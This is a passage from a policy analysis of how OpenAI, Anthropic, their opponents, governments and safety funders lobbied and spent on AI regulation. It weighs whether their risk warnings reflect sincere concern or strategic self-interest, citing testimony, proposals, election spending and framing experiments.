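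In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), opinions about policy also moved much less than beliefs. The researchers gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its energy use, or no text, and recorded their answers on scales from −100 to 100. Reading about energy use made people's view of AI's environmental effect 29 points more negative, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from an average of about 42. The text on benefits, which was largely about saving energy in buildings, raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. A frame may therefore work better when it describes exactly what the policy would pay for.

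Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist, which made almost no difference. But the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, and neither was selling AI, so the result doesn't show whether people would discount a warning from Anthropic that they would believe from a university. Slovic's work on trust suggests that they might, but people who think a company has no reason to criticise its own product might find its warning more convincing.

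Other experiments have varied the proposed regulation rather than the description of the risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. On average they preferred regulations that put safety before innovation, gave authority to governments rather than private bodies, and applied internationally. Presenting a proposal as a safety measure should therefore help it win public support. But a company that hopes to regulate itself may find that the public it persuades to put safety first also wants the government in charge.

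Opinion polls can't isolate the effect of risk framing. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June. It reported that support for oversight ranged from 78% under one framing to 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models. The latter wording combined a reason (national security) with a remedy (testing), so the lower support may reflect dislike of either one.

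None of these experiments compared support for licences, audits and liability between people who read about AI as an extinction threat, as a national-security asset and as a source of discrimination. A direct test would do so, and would attribute half of the descriptions to an AI company and half to an independent scientist. If warnings shape which rules people want, those who read about extinction should favour licences and those who read about discrimination should favour audits. If every group wanted more regulation of every kind, warnings would increase demand for a law but leave its terms to drafters and lobbyists.

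## Lobbying records of the companies that warn of danger

OpenAI and Anthropic have told lawmakers, in letters, testimony and draft rules, what they want done about the dangers they describe. If they gave their warnings to keep competitors out, they should have asked for strict rules that smaller firms would struggle to meet. Both asked for something like that in 2023, but when California considered a law in 2024, OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic asked for a weaker version. Their public requests became stricter again in 2026.

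### OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

In May 2023, Altman proposed to the Senate that a new agency license models above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. The agency would also write safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Altman said he did not want to hold back startups or open-source projects, so small developers would have been exempt, but he left open where the threshold should be. The cost would have fallen on OpenAI and its largest competitors, and the agency could have refused to license OpenAI's models as well as theirs.

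The following month, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had asked the European Union for much less. The EU's draft AI Act put heavy duties, such as documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued in a paper sent to officials in September 2022 that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself. It also opposed an amendment that would have treated a system as high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models a separate and lighter set of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents can't show how much difference OpenAI made.

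OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT, which makes the apparent hypocrisy less clear. Someone could also sincerely favour licences for powerful future models, as Altman did, and oppose regulation of products already on sale, which the EU was proposing. Still, a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

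OpenAI's opposition to California's Senate Bill 1047 is harder to explain. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required safety plans, outside audits and reports of serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that Altman had already called for similar measures in his testimony. After the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. In April 2026 the company published a policy paper that again proposed audits and incident reports.

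In its letter against the bill, OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that Congress should make the rules. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI did not criticise a single provision in the letter. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a state making such rules or to the details of this bill. But Congress was nowhere near passing a comparable law in 2024, so leaving the rules to Congress meant, in practice, having no such rules.

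In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He had proposed almost exactly that there two years earlier. The politics had changed since then, as the Trump administration was hostile to regulation and Chinese developers were catching up. A smaller danger can't explain his reversal, since the models had become more capable. If Altman had wanted licences to protect OpenAI's business, he should have wanted them more in 2025, when the company had far more revenue.

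### Anthropic and the California bills

Amodei made his own request to the same Senate subcommittee at a hearing in July 2023, two months after Altman's first appearance. He compared AI models to cars and aircraft, and said that new models should have to pass safety tests before the public could use them (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023).

A year later, in July 2024, Anthropic told California legislators that it could not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if they amended it. It asked them to:

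- stop the state from penalising a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred, and instead let courts consider the quality of its safety plan after a disaster;
- drop a proposed new state office for frontier models;
- drop a duty on cloud computing companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a large model.

Legislators dropped the new office and let the state seek penalties before a disaster only if danger was imminent. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls this waffling. OpenAI, Google and Meta, by contrast, all opposed the bill.

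Anthropic's amendments tried to reduce the state's power over every large developer, including Anthropic itself. That doesn't fit the idea that the company wanted to use the bill to hold back competitors. A company with that aim would have kept the powers that made the bill expensive to comply with and asked for a lower threshold, so that the law covered more of its smaller rivals.

Amodei later gave his reasons in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have required pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. He concluded that companies should first have to disclose their tests and safety procedures, and that legislators could use the evidence to write stricter laws later. The argument is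 reasonable, but it is in tension with his July 2023 testimony, in which he was already asking for compulsory tests.

California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, required disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed similar federal or European agreements. Anthropic already published most of what the bill required, so it would have to change little, while competitors that published less would have to do more. The former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed suspected that large companies wanted this kind of law. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own decisions, which suggests that the legal requirement does not constrain it much.

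That summer Amodei had also opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that he called it "far too blunt" and asked for a national disclosure standard instead. The plan would have spared Anthropic and its competitors the cost of complying with state laws, so his opposition fits both a sincere wish for regulation and Sacks's theory that Anthropic wanted the states to burden startups.

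### Two federal proposals in June 2026

In June 2026 the two companies published plans for a federal law eight days apart. Amodei argued in his essay that the risks had become clear, chiefly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much AI could help hackers. He wanted Congress to create a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted President Trump's recent executive order on AI to go further by making testing compulsory.

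OpenAI also asked for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examines the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend precautions, but could not enforce them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the test is closer to advice than to a condition of release, and that it would constrain companies least when CAISI had the most work.

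Anthropic published the details of its plan in a separate document, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. The table compares it with OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers hire auditors; taxpayers fund CAISI | Developers, perhaps through a common fund; perhaps taxpayers |
| Who is exempt | Developers below a threshold not yet set | Developers whose models take no more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and those with AI revenue of up to $500 million that also spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
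| Who tests | CAISI and private assessors it certifies | Private evaluators, perhaps licensed; ideally a government agency in the long run |
| Power to stop a release | None | An agency or a court, by one of several methods |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same risks | Congress overrides them only narrowly, and only after passing a federal law at least as strong as the plan |
| Liability | No "blanket" protection from lawsuits over severe harm | Compliance gives no protection from lawsuits |
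| Outside the plan | Discrimination, privacy, fraud | Anything other than the four dangers |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans both exempt startups but leave medium-sized challengers at a disadvantage. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Anthropic's plan (2026) would make fines rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which is fairer to challengers, but most of the cost of complying would still be fixed. A common fund for evaluators would remove much of the largest companies' advantage if companies paid into it in proportion to their revenue.

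Khan considers OpenAI's narrow definition of safety the most consequential choice in its plan. Most existing AI regulation deals with ordinary harms such as discrimination and fraud. These harms also create the steadiest costs for a company selling a product. By defining safety as the prevention of catastrophe, OpenAI moves much of the work to the government. Khan accepts that the definition is defensible as well as convenient. Anthropic's plan is almost as narrow, though Amodei published separate proposals on job losses with it. He raised the possibility of funding a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies", which would presumably include Anthropic.

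OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop a way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. CAISI would work with the developers and use measurements they supply. Khan expects this to give the companies more lasting influence than the wording of the law would, because whoever designs the measure decides what counts as dangerous. Slovic said almost the same about defining risk in general. Khan proposes that the government publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say.

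Anthropic's framework is stricter, but it is softer than Amodei's essay, in which he says the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic firmly recommends tests, disclosure and penalties for lying, but presents ways of blocking a model only as "possible approaches", and says legislators could start with something lighter. The agency might have to persuade a court before blocking a model. Anthropic has honest reasons to want such limits, since the US government has already taken action against it. But the limits would also make it easier for the company to resist an order to withdraw a profitable model.

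Anthropic's position on liability is the part of its plan that is hardest to explain as self-interest. Companies that ask for regulation often hope, as Philip Morris did, that complying with it will protect them in court, but Anthropic says explicitly that compliance should not. OpenAI also rejects a blanket exemption from liability, but Khan notes that OpenAI ties liability to "severe" harm without defining the term or saying how careful a company must be. People who suffered lesser injuries might have no claim under such a standard.

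### Proposals to slow the race

By September both companies were discussing the pace of AI development as well as the safety of finished models. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which he compared to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach a similar agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

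Amodei called some forms of agreement between companies "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a promise by two companies to delay their next models might count as such an agreement. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman, in a post two days later, welcomed a federal framework but said companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure the public.

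Representative Ro Khanna objected that Amodei's plan did not "go nearly far enough". He wanted a ban on self-improving AI and both civil and criminal liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation based on his ideas. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block their training or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. An agency such as CAISI would decide which safeguards a model needed at each level of capability, and could block models that lacked them. Existing liability law would remain in force. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that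 federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states mostly free to go further.

The newest element was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, except perhaps for safety work. The agency could extend the period. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and announced a delay in training its next model.

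Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, and a new model makes the research twice as fast. If the company uses the new model immediately, the next one takes 90 days. If it waits 90 days before using the new model, it does half of the work at the old speed in that time and the other half in 45 days, so the next model takes 135 days. With a 14-day wait, it takes 97 days.

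Now suppose the new model makes research ten times as fast. The next model would take 18 days without a wait, but 99 days with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore barely affects slow progress but greatly slows a runaway acceleration, which is why Amodei compares it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, told reporters that the waiting periods were too short and would still let progress become dramatically faster, according to Common Dreams. The example supports his criticism, since a company that needed 99 days per model could produce more than three generations a year.

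A waiting period most sets back the company whose newest model is most useful for research. Some of Amodei's critics therefore suspect that Anthropic has fallen behind. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its latest progress a day before Amodei's essay. But Anthropic would also have much to lose, since Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

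Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's outline. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the two standards they proposed for the industry: the limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

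OpenAI favours basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it. Khan's warning about measures applies here too, because a developer that proposes the measure has influenced which models will count as dangerous under the rules.

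### Cartels, evaluators and open models

Critics say that an agreement to slow down would create a cartel. Frontier companies spend heavily to avoid being overtaken, so if they all slowed down together, they could save money and sell their current models for longer. OpenAI says it supports shared standards because cautious companies would no longer lose ground to reckless ones. This is a good argument if the companies are honest and each is afraid to slow down alone, but members of a cartel could make it too.

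The terms of an agreement are better evidence of whether it is a cartel than the reasons given for it. A cartel would want to keep its terms private, set the pace itself and discipline newcomers. On 4 September a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify, so the idea had supporters outside the industry. Amodei's November outline would go further by letting a public agency set the pace, which would remove much of the need for a private agreement.

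Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, thinks the agency would then be the weak point. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that frontier companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep competitors out. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic's framework includes court review and equal treatment for equally capable models. These rules would restrain an agency that punished a company unfairly, but would do less to restrain one that relied too heavily on the companies' advice.

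A cartel also works only if outsiders can't supply the same product. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, says Amodei's law would bind only American companies. It also says a Chinese open-weight model was almost level with GPT-6 Astra on one index, and others cost as little as one-thirtieth as much to use. If so, American companies that slowed down would lose customers to Chinese rivals. The column nevertheless predicts that the plan would push foreign models out of the market, but that would require further restrictions on their use in the United States.

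Hot Air's main charge is that Anthropic would be regulated by its friends. Few people outside the frontier companies know how to evaluate their models. Many who do belong to the same circle as Anthropic's founders and investors, connected by effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much AI safety research. The column also makes personal allegations that it does not support, and it concedes that the evaluators are legally separate from the company. But legally separate evaluators can still be reluctant to embarrass a friend or a funder.

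Anthropic's June framework proposes several ways to keep evaluators independent. It would bar them from having a financial interest in the developer and require them to certify their independence. They might also disclose their funding, shares and board seats, and wait before taking a job with a company they had evaluated. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. These measures would address financial ties better than friendship or shared beliefs, and many are only suggestions. Khan offers a simpler solution, which is for government staff to do the evaluations themselves, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. However, many of the people qualified for those jobs would come from the same companies.

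thezvi has a different worry, that the evaluators will be too weak rather than too friendly. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them employee-like access, but in practice have given them less, partly to protect trade secrets.

Makers of open-weight models could face the heaviest burden. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* lists restrictions on open models first among the ways it says Amodei's proposals would crush his competitors. It compares them to rules, written by makers of branded medicines, that keep cheap generics off the market. The analogy is partly apt, because an open model could fail under Anthropic's framework where an equally capable closed one passed. An agency would judge a model's danger together with its active safeguards, such as filters that refuse harmful requests, and a user who has downloaded a model can remove those safeguards.

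That difference also affects risk. A generic medicine is as safe as the original, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to help people make weapons. Some rules would favour open models. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan for reporting incidents would in effect exempt developers of open models, because they can't see how people use them.

Hot Air carries a complaint that Anthropic circulated sample legislation in Congress that set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ training calculations. Current frontier models use about a hundred times as many, and California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. By itself, the lower figure would cover many models far from the frontier. But Anthropic's June framework combined the same figure with its tests of revenue and research spending, so a startup with sales of $50 million would be exempt unless it spent more than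 $1 billion a year on research. If the sample legislation left out those tests, the complaint is justified, and Amodei was wrong to say that his proposals mainly affect frontier companies.

### Public requests and private lobbying

In a June essay, Amodei asked for a government agency that could stop the release of his own products, and in a November essay he asked for one that could stop their training. People who accuse AI companies of using safety talk to avoid regulation sometimes say that the companies never ask for real government oversight, which is false if it refers to public requests. Amodei also wrote, in a line that thezvi quotes, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

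Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the November essay and agreed with many of its proposals. But he said Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, a draft that the industry had written in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. A month later, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite on both points.

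Bullock says Anthropic's people describe their support for the draft as a mistake, which he does not find plausible. He thinks the company wants to pursue recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible, despite what its chief executive writes. This is one expert's account, but it matches what Wei's interviewees said in 2024 about companies' private lobbying. The phrase "exactly one" presumably refers to bills regulating AI models, since Amodei has also endorsed bills to restrict chip exports to China.

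Bullock has also proposed a good test, in which someone writes the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, and Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose it. A bill in the new Congress would show which of them is right.

If Bullock's account is accurate, it counts against Sacks as well as Anthropic. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would not lobby for weak ones, which benefit every competitor. Warning in public while weakening the rules in private makes more sense for a company that wants to look responsible without being constrained. Such a company is still acting strategically, but it gains reputation, and the public is harmed because the rules are too light. Kokotajlo makes this accusation, and Carpenter and Moss describe this kind of capture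 as corrosive.

In the table, a request contradicts the strategic reading if it would burden the company more than its rivals and bring it no obvious benefit. A request fits both readings if either a sincere or a self-interested company might have made it.

| Company and date | Public frame | Rule requested | Effect on the company | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU, 2022–23 | Future AI could do serious harm | Lighter duties for general-purpose models | Lower costs, for rivals too | Both, but not a moat |
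| OpenAI, May 2023 | The same | Licences from a new agency | Protection from entrants; risk of refusal | Both |
| OpenAI, SB 1047, 2024 | Safety rules should be federal | A veto | No audits or state penalties | Strategic, for reputation; not a moat |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | America must keep its lead | No approval before release | Freedom to release models | Strategic; not a moat |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Self-improving AI threatens national security | Compulsory tests that cannot block release; one federal law | Modest costs; fewer state laws | Both |
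| OpenAI, November 2026 | People must stay in control | Shared limits on capability | Slower progress, for rivals too | Both |
| Anthropic, SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophe is possible, but testing is immature | Fewer powers to act before harm | Less oversight, for rivals too | Both, but not a moat |
| Anthropic, SB 53, 2025 | The public needs to see the risks | Disclosure | Little cost; more for less open rivals | Both |
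| Anthropic, June 2026 | Powerful models are like aircraft | Compulsory tests, with ways to block release | Advantage over mid-sized challengers; its own models at risk | Both; keeping full liability contradicts the strategic reading |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Progress is too fast for safety work | Coordination with government help | Less pressure to race | Both |
| Anthropic, October 2026, according to Bullock | The same | Narrow blocking powers; some state laws overridden | Less oversight, for rivals too | Strategic, for reputation; not a moat |
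| Anthropic, November 2026 | Self-improving AI could escape control | Waiting period; power to block training; states free to go further | Delays, lawsuits and state rules | Contradicts the strategic reading, unless Anthropic is behind its rivals or does not lobby for the plan |

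## Lobbying and funding records of opponents, governments and safety groups

Opponents of AI safety laws give warnings too, saying that regulation will stifle innovation and let China overtake the United States. They usually propose fewer rules or a single light federal law, and many of them would profit from these changes. If standing to profit is a reason to distrust Anthropic's warnings, it is also a reason to distrust theirs. The same test applies to governments and to the donors who fund AI safety work.

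### Innovation and China

The argument about China holds only if safety rules would slow American developers, Chinese developers would carry on regardless, and a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the rules prevent. Its strength depends on the rule. A company could lose its lead while waiting six months for a licence, but probably wouldn't lose it by publishing a safety plan. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, have used the argument against state safety rules across the country, according to Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

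Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI startups that would have to pay to comply with regulation. In 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral, a French maker of open-weight models, so rules that such models cannot meet would cost the firm money. It has also invested in OpenAI, which might gain from the same rules, but the firm's lobbying has followed the interests of the startups.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that his company could afford to release its models openly because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He added that keeping models closed would not stop China from stealing them. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe.

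Nvidia sells chips that developers use to train models, so it loses sales if they slow down or the government restricts exports. When the United States began requiring licences to export one of Nvidia's chips to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, called the export controls a failure because they encouraged Chinese firms to make their own chips. In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, he took a phone call from Trump on stage and told him that there had been too much alarm about AI and that companies could set their own pace. Nvidia also has a financial interest on the other side, since it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

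Sacks had a financial stake in AI while advising the president. The New York Times reviewed his financial disclosures in November 2025 and counted 708 technology investments he had kept, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He had sold some large holdings and obtained ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest.

Companies use the same fear of China to argue for incompatible rules, each of which would help the company that asked for it. Huang concludes that America should sell China more chips, while Anthropic (2026) concludes that it should sell fewer and that the government should stop foreign firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America could lose the race unless its developers were free to train on copyrighted work.

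### Money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network promised to oppose policies that would stifle innovation or help China, and Fortune (2025) reported that the network would follow Sacks's approach to regulation.

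Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.3 million received by the end of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and about $310,000 came from other sources, including bank interest. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz then added $25 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The group claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. The difference between that figure and the filing may consist of pledges and gifts to an affiliated non-profit, which does not have to name its donors.

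Meta set up its own super PACs. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports that the company gave $45 million to one that could work in several states and $20 million to one for California, where Meta said legislators were writing burdensome AI laws. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported in October that Meta got $25 million back shortly before the election.

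Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to three super PACs that support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Announcing the first gift, Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies it listed were for its own benefit or would hold back smaller developers, arguing that transparency rules should cover only the most powerful models. That argument does not cover the export controls on the same list, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

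In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the use of its first donation for election advertisements, which newspapers had assumed it would fund. Anthropic disclosed this restriction only when a reporter asked whether the donation complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the misunderstanding had helped Public First Action by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

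The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a non-profit of this type can usually spend up to about half of its money on elections. If it spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on candidates and stay within that limit. People at Anthropic have also given directly. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Amodei's personal gift in July. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reported that employees gave another $2.15 million in the same quarter.

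Anthropic is a large donor to Public First Action but not the only one. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of the money by then. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the share at half, apparently by dividing both of Anthropic's donations by the June total. Most of the other donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't rule out that they have commercial interests too.

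It is also unclear which side spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, though the second figure comes from Public First itself. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which relies on election filings up to 11 November, puts spending on candidates at $36.0 million by the side favouring lighter regulation and $26.8 million by the side favouring stronger regulation. Its count leaves out transfers to other committees and may miss some of what the non-profits spent on public education.

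The two networks disagree less than one might expect from their advertising budgets. Both accept some regulation and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). They mainly disagree over whether federal law should override state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework, and Public First Action would accept one only if it were comprehensive.

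Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, although it supported the law in its final, weaker form. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. His defeat is poor evidence that the industry's money persuaded voters, because his side spent nearly twice as much.

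Neither network relied on its favourite warning when it addressed voters. Advertisements against Bores attacked his past work at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities, even though a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future. Birnbaum reports that Public First's advertisements praised one Republican for her work on children's safety and another for wanting to keep AI chips from China. Trippenbach and colleagues advised campaigners to do something similar.

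In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. The industry's optimism had not persuaded most voters, two-thirds of whom said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

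Money may be more useful for blocking laws than for winning elections. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as parts of one industry buying influence, and counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors. This is fair as a complaint about money in politics, but less helpful for judging regulatory capture, because the two networks wanted to move policy in different directions.

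### Governments and national security

Since 2025 the British and American governments have treated the danger of AI mainly as a matter of national security. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

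The institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, but national security displaced discrimination from its work. This supports Gebru and Whittaker's complaint that other dangers push present harms off the agenda. However, loss of control was not the danger that displaced discrimination, and the institute still covered fraud and child abuse, which already have many victims.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In the same announcement he told CAISI to concentrate on security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for hidden dangers in foreign models. He also told it to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. CAISI's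 tests of American models remained voluntary.

That remit serves the government's economic interests as well as its security. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American ones and were much easier for attackers to hijack. The finding was useful to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, but CAISI described its tests, so other researchers could check them. Trump's claim that talk of AI's risks to humanity is a "hoax" to help China is much harder to check.

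In March 2025, OpenAI used security arguments against a competitor, DeepSeek, when it advised the White House on a national AI plan. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. OpenAI described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state. It proposed that America and its closest allies ban Chinese equipment and models that threatened users' privacy or security.

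The concern had some basis. DeepSeek stored its users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it, and Australia had already banned its products from government devices. But an American company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending any data to China. A rule aimed only at privacy would have treated DeepSeek's app differently from its downloadable model, while a ban on both would also have removed a cheap competitor. OpenAI later said that it did not want to stop people from using models like DeepSeek's, and that it was proposing easier access to American chips for countries whose data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

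The American government has also treated Anthropic's models as a security issue. The Washington Examiner reported in July 2026 that the government had lifted export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models after Anthropic added safeguards.

### The people who pay for AI safety work

Critics say Anthropic's investors also fund the campaigners who demand regulation. Erick Erickson names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz in a Townhall column. He says Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor to Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

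Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, but the column gets their roles wrong. Tallinn led the round, as Anthropic announced at the time, and Moskovitz was one of several other investors. The column's conclusion that the people who own Anthropic fund the movement is also misleading, because Amazon and Google own larger stakes and are not major backers of safety campaigns.

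Other claims in the column are weaker. It says three people who run groups funded through Tallinn's fund were the first to spread the post in which Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his September 2026 resignation. It does not name the groups, which readers could have checked against the fund's published recommendations. It also says Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on AI safety "advocacy", but Open Philanthropy's grant database includes a great deal of technical research and many scholarships, so advocacy is only part of its AI spending.

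The database also shows closer ties than the column mentions. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. On its page about the grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. These connections could easily make a funder sympathetic to Anthropic, whether or not the funder makes money from it.

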